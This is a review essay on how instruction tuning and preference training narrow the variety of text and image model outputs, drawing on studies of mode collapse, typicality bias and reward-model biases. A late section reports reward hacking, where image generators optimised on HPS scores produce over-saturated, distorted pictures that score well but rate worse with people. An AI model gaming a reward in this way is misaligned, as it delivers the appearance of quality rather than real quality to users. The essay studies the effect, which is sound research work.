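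When someone asks a model for a random number from 1 to 10, seven is a good answer, but the model shouldn't give it every time. The training data may not help, because people have favourites when they pick a number "at random", and a calibrated model would copy them. The right target is to give each number equally often, whatever the data contain.

Tuned language models do badly at this kind of task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that on prompts calling for an even choice, more than 94% of calls gave the same option. For some prompts, the favourite led by over 14 nats, which means odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the normal temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. The same models could describe the even spread they failed to produce. The paper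 links the failure to post-training for following instructions, which includes more than preference training.

Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. This request has no correct answer and no obviously correct range of answers. In both of the examples they print, Dr. Amelia cares for her ailing father. Either story would satisfy a reader who asked only once, and the repetition is visible only when someone compares the stories.

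More variety isn't always better. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.4, one story named its doctor Amari and gave her a sister, while another broke down into scraps of computer code. Because a model can vary too much, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures collapse against a target, which someone still has to choose for stories. Outputs that are more alike than the target's count as collapsed, and outputs that are less alike count as over-diverse.

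Repetition can also have causes other than ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that particular models favour particular names, such as Elara or Elias. Researchers traced one recurring pattern, involving Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. A model trained to imitate those stories will reproduce the pattern even if raters don't prefer it.

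### Objections

Users who want something different, such as free verse, can often ask for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to ask for variety, in which the user requests, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random. Lee would go further and let people steer a model's internal concepts directly.

But preference training can also weaken a model's response to such requests. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained language models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism against collectivism. They distinguish a narrow default, which a user can override, from a loss of steerability, where the override stops working. As training went on, the models took the favoured side more often by default and got worse at taking the other side when told to.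 Weaker KL penalties made this worse.

The training was deliberately one-sided and used multiple-choice questions, so we can't infer from the results how often a commercial model fails in this way. The damage was partly reversible. A little extra training in recognising which answer expressed which view raised one model's steerability from near zero to over 90%, while mostly preserving its default.

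Pictures can have the same problem. Mannering and colleagues report that preference-trained generation can override explicit requests for unattractive faces. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture meant to be minimalist that came out oily and over-rendered, but the reward model still gave it a high score. When Lee gave Midjourney examples of the style he wanted, it copied the style but kept the dense detail and the literal subjects. Users who hope to be surprised also can't specify in advance what would surprise them.

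**The training data have biases of their own.** This counts against Lee's description of a base model as an accurate model of the world. Photographers wait for good light, so rainbows in 2% of waterfall photographs don't mean that 2% of waterfalls have one at any given moment. Preference training may correct some imbalances in the data, but not those that raters don't care about. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two outputs earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model at any β. If the data contain fifteen slate roofs for every thatched one and raters have no preference between them, the ideal trained model keeps the ratio at fifteen to one.

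Still, the argument about single outputs doesn't depend on the original 2% being right. Perhaps people would like rainbows in 10% of waterfalls, or in 30%. But nobody chose 99.8%, which resulted from a reward gap and a value of β.

**Each user wants only one good result.** I think this is the best objection. A thousand people who each need a picture for a birthday card don't see one another's cards, so a generator that gives all of them rainbows may please the most people. Suppose 73% of users always want a rainbow and 27% never do. If each user gets one picture, a generator that draws rainbows 99.8% of the time satisfies 73% of users, while one that draws them 75% of the time satisfies 62%.

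The result reverses if each user gets four pictures and needs only one that suits them. The first generator still satisfies 73% of users, because its four pictures are nearly always of the same kind. The second satisfies 91%, because its sets usually contain both kinds. Creative work is often more like this, since an illustrator or a novelist tries many versions and throws most of them away.

People who didn't ask for the outputs also see them. A teacher reads thirty stories, an editor reads a month's submissions, and everyone sees the illustrations on other people's websites. They may mind that a picture resembles thousands of others even if the user who requested it doesn't. The resemblance also makes the picture less valuable to a user who wanted it to stand out.

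A larger β keeps the variety, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, claiming that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every output the reference model could produce keeps some probability. That is mathematically correct, but the probability can be very small. At β = 0.1, about one waterfall in 450 has no rainbow. At β = 0.01, the figure is fewer than one in 10^41.

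Raising β also leaves more defects in the output, because the same β applies to everything the raters care about. Suppose 20% of the base model's pictures are garbled, and people choose an intact picture over a garbled one 73% of the time, the same rate as for rainbows. At β = 0.1 the garbled pictures almost disappear, but so do the waterfalls without rainbows. At β = 1 the rainbows stay at a reasonable 5%, but 8% of the pictures are still garbled. Slocum and colleagues note that exaggerating the majority's choice can be useful when the disagreement is only random error, as is roughly the case with garbled pictures. The disagreement over rainbows may reflect real differences in taste, but the reward gap is 1 in both cases, so no single value of β can treat them differently.

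## Measured loss of variety in generated text

The rainbow calculation describes a target that real training often stops short of, so it can't show how much variety tuned language models have lost. Researchers have tried to measure this loss, mostly by giving a model the same prompt many times and comparing the answers, but they differ in what they count.

### What the measures count

Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time. Eight compare it to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, and no two use the same wording.

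One measure counts distinct sequences of up to five words. It would rate these metaphors as varied, because it can't recognise a paraphrase.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Comparing embeddings comes closer to comparing meaning, because texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers measure the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones, and average it over all pairs of answers. This measure would show that most of the metaphors are alike. But a shared subject, length and tone also raise the similarity, so the river and thief metaphors would score as fairly similar too.

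Counting ideas measures variety more directly. A person or, more often, another language model labels each answer with its main idea. If three ideas have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the plain count of three overstates the variety. Researchers therefore compute an effective number, the number of equally common ideas that would be just as spread out. One formula is exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each idea's share, and it gives 1.9 for this example. Another divides 1 by the chance that two random answers share an idea, which is 66% here, and gives 1.5. Both results depend on the labels, since a labeller who treats a gentle river and a river in flood as different ideas will count more ideas in the same text than one who groups them together.

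The Vendi score applies the entropy formula to embeddings instead of labels. It runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, up to the number of outputs. Some researchers also use a classifier to check how often answers contradict one another, which can detect opposing claims that are worded similarly.

Each measure can compare many answers to one prompt, or answers to different prompts. Comparing answers to different prompts is the better way to detect habits that persist across subjects. For example, a model might write stories that differ in plot but all open with rain on a window.

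The choice of measure can reverse the result. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared short stories from a base model and its fully trained version. The trained model's wording was more varied, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar, with the average embedding distance (1 minus the similarity) falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

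### The early result

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF. The RLHF models gave less varied answers to the same prompt. On some measures, they also tended to give more similar answers to different prompts.

RLHF clearly reduced variety in summarising, but the result is often quoted as if it applied to every task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the same researchers found no meaningful difference for following general instructions. RLHF also helped models cope better with unfamiliar inputs. The comparison starts from models that had already been through SFT, so it can't show what variety SFT itself had removed.

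### Base models against tuned ones

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 model with four tuned versions of it. Meta tuned one, and the other three came from Tulu 3, an open recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

In one experiment, researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and by a standard measure their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

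The models also played hide and seek. The model picks a hiding place, and an opponent that can see the model's probabilities searches the most likely one. The score is the percentage of rounds the model wins minus the percentage it loses. A perfectly unpredictable hider would score 71.4.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, after SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 |
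| Tulu, after DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, after reinforcement learning | −55.2 | −33.6 |

At both sizes, a little over half of the fall occurred during SFT, before any preference training. DPO accounted for most of the rest. In rock paper scissors, the falls were smaller, and DPO accounted for a larger share than SFT did.

Choosing a hiding place is a very different task from writing a poem. West and Potts also ran a small contest in which people judged poems. The base models' poems were rated the most original in every case, while the tuned models seemed to sacrifice originality for pleasantness. But people judge a poem's originality against everything else they have read, so a model could be rated highly original even if it wrote the same poem every time.

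### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The best-known claim about present models is that answers are similar across different companies' models as well as within one model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers per request. They describe 25 models in detail. The average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

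When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

As a baseline for the 0.8 similarity, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. They obtained many of the original answers and measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

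This is a serious problem for the figures on different models, because the lowest of those averages is about the same as the score for pairs with different ideas. It is less of a problem for the other figures. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, but ordinary pairs of answers did so two to three times as often. Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

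The two groups also disagree about metaphors for time. The original paper described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. The rest were scattered over many small groups. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers still varied little. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so it doesn't represent the others well.

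Neither group knows how many people would have compared time to a river, a common metaphor since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that language models give less varied output than a basic web search. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) cite another finding, that simulated populations built on RLHF models showed less conceptual variety than human ones. Both findings make it more likely that models' output is less varied than people's, but they don't settle the question for metaphors or stories.

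None of this shows that preference training is the cause. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, post-training, memorisation or something else. Models from different companies could easily resemble one another because they were trained on the same web pages or on one another's output.

### Where the loss happens

Karouzos and colleagues had better models for studying this question because the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, released a copy after each stage of training. All the copies start from the same base model, which has 7 billion parameters. The Think line is trained to reason at length before answering, the Instruct line is trained to answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first.

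The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories, and removed the reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
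| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss occurs before preference training. In the Instruct line, SFT accounts for 38 of the 66 points lost and DPO for 23. DPO acts only on the variety that SFT leaves, so its share of the total loss understates its effect. It removed 23 of the remaining 62 points (37%) in the Instruct line, but only 4 of the remaining 38 (about a tenth) in the Think line.

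Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, so the two SFT figures aren't independent. Training on new data restored about two-fifths of that loss. Think's SFT data were 2.3 million worked answers from only two other language models, while Instruct's came from several sources, which is probably why variety partly recovered.

On the story task, which is the most relevant to creative work, the base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score of about 6.9, meaning they were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. The finished Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6. The classifier still found contradictions between the trained models' stories, so the stories didn't all describe the same events. The trained models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, though the judge was a language model.

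On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues tested for this by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the correct answers had also become less varied. On one programming test, less than 10% remained. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for a finding that preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality outputs. Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect, so we don't know how much of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 consisted of stories that no reader would want.

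The study covers only one family of fairly small models. Its reinforcement learning rewarded checkable answers and used no KL penalty, so it does not test RLHF. Some of the DPO pairs in the Instruct line also reflect a GPT model's judgement rather than a person's. The study is good evidence that variety can disappear before preference training, but weaker evidence about how training on human preferences affects variety.

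### Four suspects

**Supervised fine-tuning.** The Olmo and Llama results both suggest that supervised fine-tuning reduces variety, but they don't show that it does so whatever text the model learns to imitate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this with four small models that had already been through post-training. Each model answered questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. The researchers divided the chance that two of a model's answers matched by the chance that two real respondents' answers did. For three of the four models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too alike.

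Fine-tuning the models on roughly 3,000 examples of real people's answers brought the median ratio to within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On programming problems, where two of the models began with too much variety, fine-tuning brought the ratio closer to 1 whether it had started above or below. Small amounts of data could make the ratio worse, however. For the one model that had started near the human level on the surveys, the ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

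The paper also proves that the chance of two answers matching differs between the model and people by at most √KL, where KL is the divergence from the people's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is at most 0.01 nats, the two chances are within 10 percentage points of each other. This bound works well for surveys, where matches are common and the answers come from a short list. It is much less useful for stories, because nobody has thousands of human stories for each prompt and two human stories almost never match.

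SFT, then, tends to reproduce the variety of its examples when there are enough of them, and examples from thousands of survey respondents vary far more than those from two teacher models. Training too long on the same examples can also reduce variety. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a mathematics model trained until it had almost memorised its examples had an entropy per token of 0.024, compared with 0.184 after moderate training, so at most steps it gave nearly all the probability to a single token.

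DPO's effect on the Instruct line and on Llama shows that training on preference pairs can remove a good deal of variety from a model that still has it. But models can also lose variety without preference data. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a loss of variety when the only reward was for correct answers. The loss spread even to questions the model hadn't yet solved, where trying something different would have been useful.

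The KL-penalised objective concentrates probability for the reasons given in the rainbow calculation, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that several other training objectives also reduce variety, each in its own way. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's answers fell continuously during RLHF, which seems consistent with this. The RL-Zero models, an apparent counterexample, kept 93% of their variety, but they also changed less. They won only about half of their story comparisons with the base model, and their reward had nothing to do with stories.

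**Chat formatting.** A tuned model usually receives its request inside a template that marks who is speaking. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *The Price of Format* (2025) found that these templates themselves reduce variety. If so, some comparisons between base and tuned models mix the effect of the template with the effect of tuning. West and Potts, for instance, gave each model its prompts in that model's own format. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test the template, but they did make the Think models skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 32%, and variety didn't recover, apart from small rises on two tasks, one of them story writing. The reasoning step is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the lost variety.

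The strongest evidence links the loss of variety to SFT on narrow data, but preference training also contributes, often substantially. How much it contributes depends heavily on how much variety remains after SFT, which may be why studies disagree about where the loss occurs. Kirk and colleagues found it at RLHF, while other studies, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found it at SFT for reasoning and at DPO for stories.

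### Annotators' taste for the familiar

Preference data may also narrow a model if people favour text simply because it is familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias.

Annotators' bias toward typical answers is hard to estimate because typical answers may also be better. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared answers matched for correctness. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that annotators still tended to choose the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability. Matching for correctness is sensible but not conclusive, because two correct answers can differ in clarity or grace, and a base model may well give higher probability to the clearer one. Part of the measured bias could therefore reflect annotators' good judgement.

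Even a slight bias matters, because training compounds it. Suppose annotators add a bonus of α · log π_ref(y | x) to an output's reward, where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Putting this into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where r is now the reward apart from the bonus. Take two equally good opening lines, one of them 15 times as likely as the other under the reference model. Without the bias, the ratio stays at 15 to 1, as GX-Chen and colleagues showed for equal rewards. With α = 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, annotators pick the familiar line only 57% of the time. But if β is also 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 225 to 1.

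*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the resulting collapse to the data as well as the algorithm. In this formula the collapse depends on both, since the same bias changes the exponent by only a tenth as much when β is 1. Typicality bias can't explain Olmo's loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because nobody had compared any outputs by that stage.

### Lost or only suppressed

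Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, as with the five jokes about coffee. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a range of jokes gives a typical range. The method requires no retraining, so if it works, the model must still have been able to produce the other jokes.

The method's benefit may not come from asking for probabilities. In an appendix, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with asking for a long list. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the answer set when asked for a plain list and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well both ways. The method's original wording helped the Llama model compared with a similarly placed plain instruction, but it covered less of the answer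 set than the best plain list.

The number experiment of West and Potts fits this. When they asked for ten random numbers at once instead of one, the answers from all the models became more evenly distributed, and those from the three large Tulu versions were more even than the base model's. But the tuned models did this by avoiding repeats. Their lists most often contained none, while a list of ten numbers drawn at random from 0 to 10 most often contains three. So asking for a list can restore variety without restoring the original distribution. The difference hardly matters for jokes, but it would matter for simulating a survey.

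Other instructions also increase variety. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, collected stories, slogans or uses for everyday objects in sets of 150 from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the prompts asked for something novel. Adding a request to stand out from other likely responses raised the average embedding distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and also raised automatic quality scores. Having the model first propose five broad directions, then dividing the answers among them, worked better still.

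Greater distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee more ideas, though. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread out considerably. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers that the labeller couldn't classify roughly doubled.

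Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, because training has fixed the narrowing in the model's weights. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it tested only one such change, skipping the reasoning, and never asked the model for variety. An output's low default probability is also stored in the weights, but a different prompt can still raise it. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, tested commercial models whose base versions aren't public, so nobody can tell what fraction of the missing variety their instructions recovered.

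"Suppressed" therefore seems the better word for much of the loss, perhaps most of it. The distinction matters less to someone who types "write me a story about a lighthouse" without knowing they could ask for more variety.

### People who write with these models

People can use a narrower model without their own writing becoming narrower, because they can reject its suggestions, rewrite them or give it unusual material. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect on people's writing separately, and the early experiments mostly found that it did become narrower. Besides Doshi and Hauser's result on stories, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes two others from 2024. Padmakumar and He found less varied content in essays that people wrote with InstructGPT. Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT users came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones,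 than users of another creativity tool, but that different users' ideas were more alike.

These experiments compare writers who have different kinds of help, or none, while the studies of Olmo and Llama compare a model with an earlier version of itself. The two comparisons can easily give different results. In a hypothetical class, students choosing a story's setting on their own spread evenly over 50 settings, so two students match 2% of the time. If half of them instead accept a suggestion from a model that offers seven settings equally often, roughly the variety of Olmo's base model, two students match about 5% of the time. If the model offers three, which is closer to the trained versions, they match about 10% of the time.

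A study that compared the class with and without the trained model would find a rise of eight points, but three of those would have come from any shared source of suggestions, including a model never trained on preferences. Separating the two effects requires a third group that writes with an untuned model. Padmakumar and He included such a group, using plain GPT-3, and found a significant loss of diversity only among the essays written with InstructGPT. That points to the tuning, but InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

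## Style and quality: what ratings do to prose, images and music

People who complain that something "sounds like AI" may mean that they have come across something similar before. Often, though, they mean that it has a recognisable style, such as neat endings or glowing light, or that it is bad. The last two complaints are not about a loss of variety, and either can be true without the other.

Style and quality can change independently. A magazine can have a strong house style, say dry and faintly amused, and still publish excellent articles on very different subjects. If a story generator starts making mistakes about which characters are in the room, its westerns and fairy tales both get worse but stay as different from each other as before. Ratings could cause either kind of change, or they could push a model towards a style that really is better.

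### How predictable the prose is

A common complaint about model prose is that it is predictable. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tried to measure this with short stories from the *New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. At each point in a story, a language model read the text so far and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored both versions by their surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with 1% has 4.6.

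Across 28 models, human authors' sentences were two to four times as surprising as the models' own. For base models, the ratio was between about 2.1 and 2.3. Post-training raised the ratio in 18 of 22 comparisons, including from 2.2 to 3.9 for one small Gemma model. The ratio hardly changed for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small.

These ratios exaggerate the difference. A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so it will nearly always score its own sentences as less surprising than someone else's. When Sui had a separate Llama model score the sentences of four tuned models, the ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16, so most of the original gap came from models scoring their own sentences.

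The comparison of base and tuned models relies entirely on self-scoring. It shows that tuned models spread their probability over fewer words, which is consistent with the loss of variety in Olmo and Llama, but not that a reader would find their sentences more predictable than the base model's. It also doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning, because it treats post-training as a whole. Sui partly blames the KL penalty for the narrowing, although in the standard objective that penalty limits narrowing.

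Another of Sui's measures held up better when the scorer changed. For each sentence, Sui compared the likelihood the scorer assigned with and without the preceding story. With the separate scorer, the preceding story typically made each token of a *New Yorker* author's sentence about 3.7 times as likely, compared with 5.6 to 6.9 times for the four models' sentences. The models therefore seem to rely more on the preceding text. In the self-scored results, this gap was about a quarter wider for stories than for news or student essays.

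Predictable sentences can still be good, however. Sui tested whether surprise is linked to quality by scoring sentences with a reward model trained on experts' writing preferences. More surprising sentences scored higher, but the average correlations were only 0.07 for human authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models'. That accounts for about 1% of the variation in quality at most, so it is hard to see why Sui calls the correlation strong in the paper's conclusion. The study is reasonable evidence that tuned models write predictably, but very weak evidence that this makes the writing worse.

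### Expert and general readers

Readers can judge quality more directly. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked language models and 28 writers from leading American writing programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The models and writers received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content.

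The same 28 writers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human-written and one generated, without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. 516 college-educated general readers made the same comparisons. Chakrabarty and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the instructions alone. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

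| Share of comparisons won by the AI excerpt | Models with instructions only | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, on quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, on closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, on quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The first column converts the published odds ratios because they are easy to misread. The experts' ratio for quality was 0.13. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The ordinary odds are √0.13, or 0.36 to 1, which is a 27% chance of choosing the AI excerpt. The experts clearly preferred human writing, but they chose it about three times as often as AI writing, while the paper describes ratios of this size as a six- to eightfold preference.

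The experts had strongly disliked the earlier versions, but after fine-tuning they modestly preferred the quality of the machine's prose, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 63%. The AI detector Pangram identified 97% of the excerpts from the first test as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

So GPT-4o could already produce prose that experts liked, or needed little more training to do so. Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author. The results didn't depend on how much the author had published, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly removed the model's usual style instead of slowly teaching it a new one. Twenty samples in the prompt had not been enough to remove the usual style.

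This makes post-training a likely source of the default style, but the experiment can't confirm it. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test a base model, and training on an ordinary mixture of web pages might also produce bland prose that further training on novels would improve. Even if post-training is responsible, GPT-4o had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and either could be the cause.

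The general readers' choices give some support to the idea that ratings are involved. They preferred the models' default prose to the experts' writing 57% of the time, so raters with similar tastes would have rewarded it. But they preferred the fine-tuned prose to the experts' writing by a wider margin, so popular taste can't fully explain why models write as they do. If none of the outputs raters see resembles a good novelist's prose, their choices can't move the model toward it. Chakrabarty and colleagues never compared the default and fine-tuned versions directly, though, so the evidence that readers prefer the fine-tuned prose is indirect.

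It is also unclear exactly what the experts disliked. Before fine-tuning, excerpts that the detector scored as more machine-like did worse with the experts. Cliché density accounted for 16% of that effect, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

The human writers had a disadvantage too, because they were imitating other authors for 450 words. Readers might have judged differently if the same people had submitted their own best stories. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the first test covered 50 authors and three models, all now old, while the second covered 30 authors and only GPT-4o.

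### Colour, detail and realism in pictures

Developers of image generators often want training to produce a particular look. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which introduced an early preference-training method, listed finer details, better lighting and vivid colours among the method's benefits. Raters presumably liked these features. Reward models also have odder biases that nobody asked for. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to images with purple tones and ImageReward to images with overexposed areas.

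Shen and colleagues tested the effect of training a generator on such scores. They used several methods to train FLUX.1-dev, a strong image generator that anyone can download, on version 2.1 of HPS. Trained annotators then rated pictures for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The table gives the share of ratings in the top category, "excellent".

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPS score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
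|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Trained with ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained with DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Trained with DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained with SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL and DanceGRPO raised the reward score but cut the share of excellent human ratings for realism by about a third. Human ratings for aesthetics and overall quality fell too, so this over-optimisation reduced quality as well as changing style. DRaFT also raised the score but left the ratings almost unchanged.

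Shen and colleagues invented SRPO, which uses the same reward model but scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, one with a desirable quality added, such as realism, and one with an undesirable quality. The reward is the difference between the two scores. If the reward model scores red pictures higher under both prompts, that bias largely cancels out. The ordinary HPS score didn't rise, but excellent ratings for realism became nearly five times as common.

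That suggests the reward model contained useful information about realism that training on its plain score failed to use. The researchers had a stake in the result, and they wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT for the comparison. Still, a developer who looked only at the HPS score would have picked ReFL over SRPO.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result with a weaker generator, Janus-Pro-1B. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, along with bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. HPS was a poor detector of such flaws. In 202 pairs of one flawed and one sound picture, it scored the sound picture higher 53% of the time. A common aesthetic score did so only 42% of the time, which means it rated the flawed picture higher more often than not.

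But the trained generator did better than the original on WISE, an image-generation benchmark, where its realism score rose from 0.355 to 0.452 and its aesthetic score from 0.379 to 0.612. Generators trained with rewards for matching the prompt produced simpler scenes built around the requested objects, with the same kinds of distortion, and they also beat the original on every WISE score. Hong and colleagues call all this reward hacking. The distortions fit that description, but they don't show that the training did more harm than good.

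The two studies may have reached different results because their generators differed in quality before training. A weak generator has many faults that almost any rater would notice, so training on even a crude score can improve it. FLUX had fewer obvious faults, so more of what training could still change may have reflected the reward model's particular biases. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies also used different judges.

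Hong and colleagues then added a second reward that penalised visible flaws. This raised the HPS-trained generator's realism further, to 0.576, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547. Some of the qualities that had raised the aesthetic score were apparently incompatible with looking real. Which version is better depends on whether the user cares more about realism or aesthetic appeal.

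The length of training also matters. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows images from step 780, late in one training run, that include unrequested people and have drifted towards an animated style. A KL penalty delayed these changes.

### Requests for ugly or sad pictures

A polished default is less of a problem if users can turn it off. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether they can, using 300 ordinary picture descriptions. They had a language model rewrite each description to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as bad lighting or clashing colours. They then generated one picture from the original and one from the rewrite, and the same language model judged which better fitted the rewrite. Its judgements agreed well with people's.

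One study compared FLUX.1-dev with DanceFlux, a version trained further on HPS and on a measure of how well pictures match their prompts. Each request had a plain version and an unconventional version with extra instructions. For about 64% of the requests, the picture DanceFlux made for the unconventional version matched that version no better than the picture it made for the plain one.

Facial expressions changed too. The researchers wrote 30 neutral prompts and inserted one of four emotions into each. BLIP, an image-and-text model, then scored how well the face showed the requested emotion, from 0 to 1.

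| Requested emotion | FLUX.1-dev | DanceFlux |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Sad | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Fearful | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Angry | 0.51 | 0.27 |

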